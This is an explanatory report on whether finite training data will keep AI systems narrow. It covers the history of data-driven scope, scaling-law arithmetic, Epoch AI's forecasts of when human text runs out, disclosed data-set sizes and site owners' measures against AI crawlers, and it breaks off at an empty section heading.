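# Will limits on training data keep AI systems narrow?

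## Why did early AI systems do only one task, and what widened their scope?

Modern artificial intelligence systems learn tasks such as recognising a cat or translating a sentence from examples, rather than from rules written by engineers. An automatic procedure adjusts a large mathematical function until its outputs fit the examples, so what a system can do depends heavily on which examples its developers had. Until the late 2010s, a typical system was trained on one data set for one task. Developers then trained language models on a large part of the public web, and a single model could translate, summarise and answer questions. The supply of such text is finite, and researchers disagree about whether this will leave AI systems with permanent gaps or whether developers will find ways round the shortage.

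An AI system's scope is the range of tasks it does competently, and a narrow system has a small scope. Knowing how data came to determine scope helps in judging whether data limits will keep it small.

### How training works

Nearly all the systems discussed below are neural networks, which are functions with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with the parameters at random values. The training program runs an example through the network, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the output was), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions the outputs are mostly right. The developer then freezes the parameters and puts the model to use.

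A language model's training example is a stretch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about 0.8 of an English word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

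Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. All three stages use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed, which researchers count in FLOP. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token.

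### Two systems with closed data sets

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that online workers sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 a yearly contest, described by its organisers in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), gave every team the same part of the collection. That part held about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the program's five best guesses did not include the right category. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won, and to 3.57% in 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

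People called the 2015 result superhuman, which was true on that test, but a network of this kind has only 1,000 output values, one for each category. Given a photograph of something outside those categories, it still returns names from the list. It cannot count the dogs in a picture, describe what they are doing, or read the sign behind them. Each training example paired an image with only a category name, so however far training lowered the loss, it would not have produced those abilities. A team that wanted a system for reading X-rays had to collect labelled X-rays.

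AlphaGo, a Go program built at Google DeepMind, is a more instructive case because its makers could go beyond the data they started with. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how they trained it. They first trained a network to predict strong players' moves, using 29.4 million board positions from 160,000 games played on an internet server. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly. They then had the network play against earlier versions of itself, using reinforcement learning to favour moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the one trained only on human games more than 80% of the time.

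AlphaGo also needed a network to estimate who was winning, but the human games provided too little independent data to train it well. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same final result, so the 29.4 million positions contained much repeated information. The network memorised outcomes, with an error of 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated over 30 million new games by self-play and trained the network on one position from each. Its error was now 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new games, which means that the memorising had nearly stopped. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

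Practice removed the shortage of human data that appeared in 2015, but it did not widen AlphaGo's scope. AlphaGo took a 19 by 19 grid as input and chose a point on that grid as output. Many of its 48 input features described things that exist only in Go, such as how many empty points adjoin a chain of stones. Even within Go, the network that estimated the winner had trained only on games with a komi of 7.5 (the bonus points White gets for moving second), whereas a human player could adjust to a different komi after a one-sentence explanation. When the team staged handicap games, they used a non-standard handicap system to keep the komi at 7.5.

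Early AI systems were narrow because of their training examples and the format of their inputs and outputs, not because of their method of learning. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that a network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, yet the same learning algorithm can master both games, as DeepMind's later program AlphaZero did. If the same sort of procedure were given a much wider range of examples, in a format that can express almost any task, scope might widen by itself.

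### Learning tasks from ordinary text

In a 2019 paper for OpenAI, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues described existing systems as "narrow experts" and suspected that training on one task in one domain was a major cause. Researchers had tried to widen the range of examples by combining task-specific data sets. The two most ambitious attempts at the time had combined 10 and 17 pairs of data set and training objective. Radford and colleagues thought this approach would never get far enough. Machine-learning systems need hundreds to thousands of examples to pick up a general pattern. If the pattern is how to do tasks, each whole data set counts as one example, so people would have to build hundreds or thousands of data sets by hand.

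A single-task system estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the right output for an English paragraph depends on whether someone wants it translated or summarised. The task, input and output can all be written as one string of text, such as an instruction to translate into French, followed by the English and then the French. A model that predicts this string token by token is translating when it reaches the French part. The loss on the French part is included in the loss on the whole string, so a model with the lowest possible loss overall would also have the lowest possible loss at translating.

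No model reaches the lowest possible loss, and in preliminary experiments Radford and colleagues found that learning this way was much slower than learning from data built for the task. The idea was attractive because the strings already exist, on a great many pages that nobody wrote as training data. For example, a news story quotes a politician in French and then gives the English, or a forum post asks a question and someone answers it underneath.

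To collect such pages, the team followed every outbound link on the social site Reddit that had at least three net upvotes, which they took as a sign that someone had found the page worth reading. After cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents remained, containing 40 gigabytes of text. The team trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict this text, then tested it on standard tasks without further training.

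GPT-2 could attempt a broad range of tasks, but it did most of them poorly. It scored 55 on a set of conversational questions about a passage, where people score about 89. That score matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on over 127,000 examples of the task. GPT-2 also produced summaries when the researchers added "TL;DR:" after an article, but these barely beat three sentences picked from the article at random. Without the cue, its summarization score dropped by 6.4 points. It answered 4.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly. Radford and colleagues judged its performance far from usable in practice.

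GPT-2's ability to translate surprised its developers most. They had deliberately filtered out pages that were not in English, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the training data, about 500 times less than similar projects normally used. GPT-2 nevertheless scored 11.5 at translating French into English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. This was a poor result, since the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5, but GPT-2 had learned to translate a little from very little French and a great deal of English. A system can evidently acquire a skill that its data hardly cover if it can draw on related skills that the data cover well.

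GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), followed with 175 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to get rid of fine-tuning, which still took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task. They kept the parameters fixed and put the task in the prompt, the text the model continues. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt held only a plain-language instruction. The one-shot setting added one worked example, and the few-shot setting added as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

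GPT-3 scored 81.5 with only an instruction, and 85.0 with a few examples, on the conversational questions where GPT-2 had scored 55. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which was then the highest score for any system that didn't look things up. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and use an invented word in a sentence after one definition. It did badly at judging whether one statement follows from another and on some reading-comprehension tests. Brown and colleagues also found that examples in the prompt often helped larger models more.

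These scores don't show whether a model that picks up a task from a prompt is learning something new or recognising a task it met many times in pretraining. Brown and colleagues left the question open. If prompting mostly selects among tasks already present in the pretraining text, then the system will lack whatever tasks the text lacks, and its scope can grow only as far as the data allow. The invented words are weak evidence against this, since no web page had used them. GPT-2's French fits either explanation, because its training data contained some French, but very little.

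### What more data buys

In 2020, researchers generally attributed this progress to model size. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed this advice, and over the next two years the largest models grew to 530 billion parameters while their training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

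Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was wasteful. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because human writing is never wholly predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as D grows. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

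The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. At the research institute Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter as the best ratio, which contradicted the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had found by two other methods and used in practice. With corrected constants the formula also gives about 20:

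L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

If D stops growing, a larger model can reduce the loss only so far. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.9739, the sum of a constant 1.8172, a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752. If there is no more text and the developer uses a hundred times the compute to train a model a hundred times larger, the size penalty falls to 0.0164, but the data penalty stays the same and the loss is 1.9088. Using the same compute on ten times the parameters and ten times the text would give a loss of 1.8862. No model trained once through the smaller text can match that, because even with infinitely many parameters its loss would be 1.8924, the sum of the constant and the data penalty.

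Under this formula, when data runs out, each increase in model size still lowers the loss, but by less and less, and the loss approaches a floor that only more data can lower. The formula assumes that no text is repeated, because Hoffmann and colleagues always trained for less than one epoch (a complete pass over the data).

Putting the sizes of four well-known models into the corrected formula shows how lopsided the field had become by 2022:

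| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| MT-NLG 530B | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 |

These penalties are rough estimates because the models were trained on different collections of text and are all larger than any model in the original fit. Even so, the three largest models clearly lacked data far more than they lacked parameters.

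Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla (last row of the table) with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. On examination questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. The result is convincing, though Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is a single comparison at large scale.

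*Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly fits and extrapolates better. On one restricted set of training runs, it accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, compared with 95.4% for the formula above. For this report, the exponents matter less than the practical advice to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Since compute is proportional to their product, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216.2 trillion.

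Developers responded by enlarging their data sets. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes were roughly 10 billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion. In 2025 Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, including tokens from images and video. Among developers who publish the number, that is growth of a few thousandfold in six years.

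Part of this growth goes beyond what the formula recommends. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that will run its model billions of times also cares what each run costs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately overtrain, which means they train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio calls for so that it is cheap to use. Overtraining further increases the demand for data.

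Comparisons of training data size need care because sources count data differently. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* counts each distinct example once, however many times a system trains on it, whereas developers often report the total number of tokens processed. Images, board positions and words also have no common unit, so AlphaGo's 29.4 million positions and ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures cannot be compared directly with GPT-3's tokens.

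### Running short and staying narrow

Discussions of data limits tend to conflate the prediction that developers will run short of training data with the prediction that AI systems will stay narrow. Either can be true without the other.

AlphaGo was narrow even though it had no shortage of training data. Once it could play against itself, its developers could generate as many positions as their computing power allowed. Training on a trillion positions would still have produced a program that could only play Go on a 19 by 19 board.

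The best example of a data shortage without narrowness is more recent and less clear-cut. Forethought thinks AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. If that is right, the shortage of text did not stop systems from gaining abilities. But this is a judgement about a counterfactual, and it concerns the overall pace of progress more than its breadth. In the same essay, Forethought acknowledges that what models learn through RL still seems to carry over to other tasks only to a limited degree. So 2025 is decent evidence that systems can keep improving when text is scarce, but weaker evidence that they will improve at everything.

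The two predictions diverge because the formula's D counts tokens regardless of their subject, and the loss is an average over whatever text the developer collected. If that text contains nothing about how to calibrate a particular machine, not having learned about the machine doesn't raise the model's loss. The loss can therefore fall for years without this gap in the model's knowledge closing.

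### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought offers a more useful division, which it credits to Herbie Bradley, into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short on quantity needs more data of a kind it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A developer short on quality needs better demonstrations of the same skills, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems instead of whatever students post online. Removing bad material also raises quality. A developer short on coverage needs data on skills missing from its collection. Forethought's examples are operating machines in a factory and building a financial model in a spreadsheet. A developer may have plenty of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one.

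The history above includes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. AlphaGo's network for estimating the winner had too little data, and self-play supplied more. Far larger scrapes of the web were available for GPT-2, but many of their documents were unintelligible, so the team used Reddit votes as a filter and accepted a smaller collection. GPT-2's training data also contained almost no French, which its training on English partly made up for.

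The loss formula deals directly with the quantity of data and only indirectly with its quality. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger data sets help only when the data are good. Besiroglu and colleagues mention later work which found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with better data, so quality can replace some quantity. Neither quantity nor quality does much for coverage, the range of tasks represented in the data. A million more excellent encyclopedia articles will not teach an AI system to build a financial model unless what it learns from them transfers to that task.

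Shortages of coverage affect scope most directly, and they have changed what "narrow" means. The ImageNet classifiers and AlphaGo were narrow because each did one thing. Large language models do thousands of tasks, so people now use "narrow" to mean uneven ability, where a system does some tasks at the level of an expert and others worse than a beginner.

The unevenness was visible in 2022. Chinchilla, trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 examination subjects, the same in two, and lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It averaged 67.6% overall but scored above 90% in United States foreign policy and sociology. Those scores are now out of date, but AI abilities are still uneven. Forethought calls them "spiky" and links the weak spots to scarce data. It gives the example of AI research, where there is plenty of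 code to learn from but very little that records good research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running.

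## How much human text is there, and when would training use it all?

Shortages of quantity are easier to forecast than shortages of quality or coverage, because researchers can count tokens. In the best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) estimated the data stock, which is all the public human-written text that developers could in principle train on, and compared it with the growth of training data sets. They rebuilt the forecast in 2024, with 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock.

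### Counting the text on the web

There is no register of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues started by estimating the size of Google's index, the collection of pages its search engine can return. Google reports roughly how many results it has for any word. If a word appears on one in every thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The team repeated this with 100 words, some common and some rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely between words, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They also depended on the source of the counts, since Google's ordinary search page showed about half as many results as the programming interface the team used.

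The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token corresponds to about 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median of 510 trillion tokens is somewhat higher, presumably because the team simulated a lopsided range of values for each quantity. The same calculation for Common Crawl, which holds 75 billion distinct addresses, gives about 131 trillion tokens.

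The team estimated the amount of text on the whole web from the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. They used statistics from the big platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They then assumed that the average user had written the same amount in every earlier year, multiplied that amount by the number of users in each year, and added up the results. The total includes text that search engines can't reach, such as most Facebook posts, so they treat it as an upper limit.

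| Stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

The forecast relies on an estimate of how much text is on the indexed web, which assumes that Common Crawl is a fair sample. There is some reason to doubt this, because about 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, while one observatory of languages online puts the English share of web content at about 20%. If the observatory is right, there could be up to 2.25 times as much text as estimated.

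The web hardly appears to grow when measured this way. Google's index fluctuated over the decade before 2024 with no upward trend, although the text on an average page grew by 2% to 4% a year. Villalobos and colleagues found the index's lack of growth surprising and offered several explanations. Between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so new pages may mostly be replacing dead ones. Google may keep its index at a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages. Most new internet users live outside Western countries, and Google and Common Crawl may both miss growth there. The team settled on an estimate that the total amount of text grows by between 0% and 10% a year.

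An error in the stock's growth rate would make little difference to the date. If the stock grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, there would be about 2.4 times as much text after a decade, and training data sets had been growing by that factor every year. AI also writes some of the new text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Most of that presumably stays in private conversations, but a crawl of the web today will contain more machine-written text than a crawl from 2020.

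Developers could pay people to write more, but not enough to matter for pretraining. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, comparable to the amount of text in Common Crawl. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

The forecast also leaves out images and video, which the team estimated to be equivalent to 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion text tokens. The video figure looks too low on their own assumptions. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube a year, and YouTube has 7% of internet traffic. Scaled up to the whole internet, ten years of video at 30 tokens a second comes to roughly 4,000 trillion tokens. But 30 tokens a second is a guess. If the useful part of a video is mostly the speech, the rate is at most 5 tokens a second and the total is at most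 about 700 trillion.

### From raw text to usable text

Much of the indexed web is spam, boilerplate and near-duplicates. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues looked at, ordinary filters cut part of Common Crawl to 20% of its original size, and the best model came from keeping only half of what was left. Training on the discarded text would have been no better than repeating the best 10%. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

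They then raised their estimate because developers can train on the same text more than once. A second pass teaches a model less than fresh text would, so the adjustment uses effective data, the amount of fresh text that would train an equally good model. Published experiments suggested that repetition could multiply effective data by at most 3 to 15. The team capped the factor at 5, since reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make.

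In a summary of the new version, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They put the gain from repetition at 2 to 5 times. The 300 trillion figure can be roughly reproduced from the middle of each range. The geometric mean of 10% and 40% is 20%, and that of 2 and 5 is about 3.2. Taking 20% of 510 trillion gives 102 trillion distinct tokens, and repetition raises this to about 320 trillion.

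So most of the 300 trillion tokens are repeats of the same text, and the amount of distinct, usable human text is closer to 100 trillion.

### How fast demand grows

Villalobos and colleagues estimated future demand by combining two projections, one of which extends the historical trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training data sets grew by a factor of 2.4 (0.38 orders of magnitude) a year. The largest data sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so on this trend they would pass a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) by about the end of the decade.

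The other projection starts from computing power. Training compute C is about 6ND for a model with N parameters and D tokens, and at the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20. Substituting gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore:

D = sqrt(20C/6)

Demand for data grows with the square root of compute. The team used this relationship to convert an existing forecast of the largest training runs, which allowed for limits on chips, electricity and money, into a projection of tokens used. This projection stays close to the historical trend until around 2030 and then flattens. The team gave equal weight to this projection and the one based on the historical trend.

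Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it the largest known training run in Epoch AI's listing. For that much compute, the formula gives a D of 41 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, D would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year (the square root of 5) and reach 400 trillion tokens in the spring of 2028, just under three years after Grok 4's release.

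### When demand meets supply

That calculation uses a target of 400 trillion tokens because supply and demand cross at roughly that point in the forecast, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues don't say why this differs from the headline stock of 300 trillion, but the reason is probably growth of the web. A stock of 300 trillion in 2024 that grows by up to 10% a year would be between 300 and 440 trillion by 2028.

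The median crossing year is 2028, and the 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. The interval is this narrow, even though the stock could be anywhere between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens, because demand multiplies by 2.4 every year. At that rate, a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by only about 2.6 years, so the date would be badly wrong only if the projected growth of demand were wrong. For the same reason, new sources of text would not delay the crossing by much. The team estimated that adding the text on closed platforms and in messaging apps would delay it by about a year and a half.

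Overtraining brings the date forward. A developer who uses five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter needs about 2.2 times as much data (the square root of 5) for the same compute, and would use up the stock in 2027. To see how much overtraining was likely, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer with a fixed amount of compute who chooses a model's size, training data and price to maximize profit. The most profitable amount of overtraining depends on how strongly customers respond to quality and price, which nobody knows well. Depending on the assumptions, it ranges from almost none to about 100 times, which they calculated would have used up the stock in 2025. They noted that Meta had overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by about 10 times.

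After training has used all the human text, developers could still improve their models by making them larger and training them on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in optimally used compute would. It would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and they thought it could sustain three to six more years of slowing gains.

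The loss formula also suggests that much of the possible gain from adding more text of the same kind was already gone by 2025. Its data penalty was 0.075 for Chinchilla, and it falls to about 0.023 at 36 trillion tokens and just under 0.010 at 400 trillion. It is very uncertain whether the formula holds at these sizes, because they are far larger than any data set used in the original fit.

### How the forecast has done so far

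The 2022 version predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages alone could train better models than curated collections. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this finding raised the supply of high-quality text by a factor of 5, and that training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. They moved the predicted date to 2028.

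The 2022 forecast predicted demand well. Developers did pass 10 trillion tokens in 2024, when Epoch AI lists 15 trillion for Llama 3 in April and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in September. Much more of the web turned out to be worth training on than the forecast had assumed, so developers didn't run short. The estimated stock of text grew more than tenfold in two years without a matching increase in writing, so the estimate deserves some suspicion. It could also shrink, for instance if site owners stop developers from collecting their pages. No comparably detailed estimate appears to have replaced the 2024 one.

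The newer forecast has had two years to be tested. Starting at 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and multiplying by 2.4 a year gives the trend in this table, which compares it with some of the largest data sets that developers have disclosed:

| Year | Trend (trillion tokens) | Disclosed (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | Llama 3.1: 16; Qwen2.5: 18 |
| 2025 | 24 | Llama 4: 30; Qwen3: 36 |
| 2026 | 58 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 33 |

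The figures for 2024 and 2025 are from Epoch AI, which gives 30 trillion tokens for the Llama 4 models, though Meta gave 40 trillion for the Scout version. The 2026 figure is from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Disclosed data sets were ahead of the trend in 2025, then stopped growing for about a year while the trend more than doubled. The gap is wider if the right growth rate is 3.7 times a year, Epoch AI's current figure for language data sets. If growth resumed in mid-2026 from 33 trillion tokens at 2.4 times a year, demand would reach 400 trillion in 2029.

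Epoch AI's list has one outlier, a figure of 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The list gives only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. The 150 trillion appears to be an estimate rather than a number OpenAI disclosed, since dividing the listed training compute by six times the 5.1 billion parameters the model uses for each token gives about 160 trillion. Some of that compute probably went into reinforcement learning, in which case the pretraining data set was smaller.

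The disclosed numbers also include synthetic data. The pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of fully open models, included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The amount of text in a token varies too. The 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' methods of dividing text, because some of Motif's tokens span several words. Differences of this size matter little when the stock of human text is uncertain by a factor of ten. Synthetic data matters more, because including it makes the use of human text appear to have grown more than it has, so the true growth is even less than the table suggests.

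A more serious problem is that the largest developers don't publish the size of their training data. European Union law now requires them to publish summaries of the data, but for size they only tick one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the top box for text in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), and included synthetic data in its description of that text. xAI ticked the same box in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). So did the developers of SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, according to the comparison of 11 summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

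A model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 400 trillion would look identical in these summaries. The European Commission limited the detail partly to protect trade secrets, according to its *General FAQ*. Some summaries are also missing. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the Irish research group AIAL, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

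### Does demand still follow the formula?

The formula assumes that developers put their compute into pretraining. In 2025 they put a growing share into reinforcement learning, which uses little new human text. Total training compute also didn't rise with every release. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier.

Shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning would delay the crossing only briefly if pretraining kept growing. If half of Grok 4's compute had gone to reinforcement learning, the formula would give 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. With compute still growing fivefold a year, demand would make up the difference in about five months. Even if reinforcement learning permanently took 90% of all compute, the delay would be less than a year and a half. But if developers hold pretraining steady and put all the growth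 into reinforcement learning, demand for text stops rising and the crossing may never come.

Overtraining pulls the other way, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how far. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters process any given token, in this case 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. Pretraining it on 33 trillion tokens took roughly 10^25 FLOP, about 2% of the estimate for Grok 4. For that much compute, the formula gives a data set of about 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used nearly six times as much. (The classic ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use every parameter on every token. Counting all 1.6 trillion, DeepSeek's ratio is 21, but only the 49 billion active ones determine the compute.)

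A developer with fairly modest compute can evidently use about as much text as the formula gives for the largest known run. If a company with 5 × 10^26 FLOP overtrained to the same degree, it would need about 240 trillion tokens, not far below the effective stock. That is probably too high for a leading model, because overtraining takes more compute as models get larger, and Villalobos and colleagues observed that developers do less of it near the frontier. But the plausible range for the biggest closed models is still about 30 trillion to nearly 240 trillion tokens, and outsiders can't narrow it much. Evidence from open models suggests that 2028 is a little early, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether that holds for closed models.

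### Has the data already run out?

Some prominent people in the industry have said the supply has already run out. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data", because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. A month later Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said that in 2024 AI companies had used up essentially all human knowledge for training.

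Sutskever's claim holds up well if it is about growth. The stock of text grows by at most 10% a year, by the Epoch AI team's estimate, while developers were more than doubling their data sets. Peak oil, the obvious comparison, is likewise the point when production stops rising, while plenty of oil is left. Read this way, his claim could be true even if there are several more years of unused text.

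Musk's claim is false if he meant all public text. The largest disclosed data sets at the time had 15 to 18 trillion tokens, while the indexed web had roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens. He may have meant only the best material, such as books, scientific papers and encyclopedias. The 2022 forecast estimated that there were 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that they would run out in 2024, as he said, but it was wrong because filtered web pages turned out to be a good substitute.

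His claim is more plausible if he meant the text that developers can easily get. Common Crawl, a web archive that anyone can download, has about 130 trillion tokens before filtering. If 10% to 40% of that is usable, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion, and the data sets in the table above all fall within that range. Developers may therefore have used most of the good text in the archive. Most of what remains is on pages outside it, which developers have to collect themselves.

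## Can developers still get the data that exists?

To collect pages that Common Crawl doesn't have, a developer runs its own crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches. Site owners used to accept crawlers because search engines sent them visitors, but AI companies send very few. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) quotes figures from mid-2025 in which Google's search crawler copied about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, compared with about 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's. Many owners now try to block AI crawlers, and some charge them for access.

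### How sites keep crawlers out

Site owners usually restrict crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists crawlers by name and the pages each should not visit. An owner who doesn't want to supply OpenAI with training data can disallow its crawler, GPTBot. Nothing enforces the file, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all complied with it.

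Other companies have been less scrupulous. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare documented that Perplexity, an AI search company, fetched disallowed pages with crawlers that hid their identity. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) estimated that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3%. TollBit sells paywalls for bots, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. Its count also includes requests from chatbots that fetch a page to answer someone's question, and OpenAI holds that robots.txt may not apply to those, according to PPC Land.

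A page can still end up in training data even if every crawler follows the site's rules. If an owner disallows OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, but not Common Crawl's, CCBot, OpenAI can still get the page from Common Crawl's archive. Owners who block CCBot for this reason also keep the page from historians and researchers who use the archive.

Terms of service can forbid all AI training, whichever crawler copies the text. Most crawlers ignore the terms, but violating them may give the site's owner grounds to sue. A paywall works better because it keeps crawlers from reaching the text.

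Hosting networks can also refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) described this kind of blocking as effective but little used. It became much easier in July 2025, when Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers. A year later, Cloudflare announced stricter settings (Lee and Becker, *Your site, your rules*). From 15 September 2026, it would block training crawlers by default on new customers' pages with ads. It would also start treating crawlers that serve both search and training, such as Googlebot, as training crawlers. Site owners who block training would therefore risk disappearing from Google's results unless they opted out of this change.

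Cloudflare also lets site owners charge crawlers. A crawler that requests a page gets the standard web code for "payment required" and must pay to get the page. According to TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026), Cloudflare is switching from payment per copy to payment per use, because an AI company can copy a page once and use it a thousand times.

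### How much text the restrictions take away

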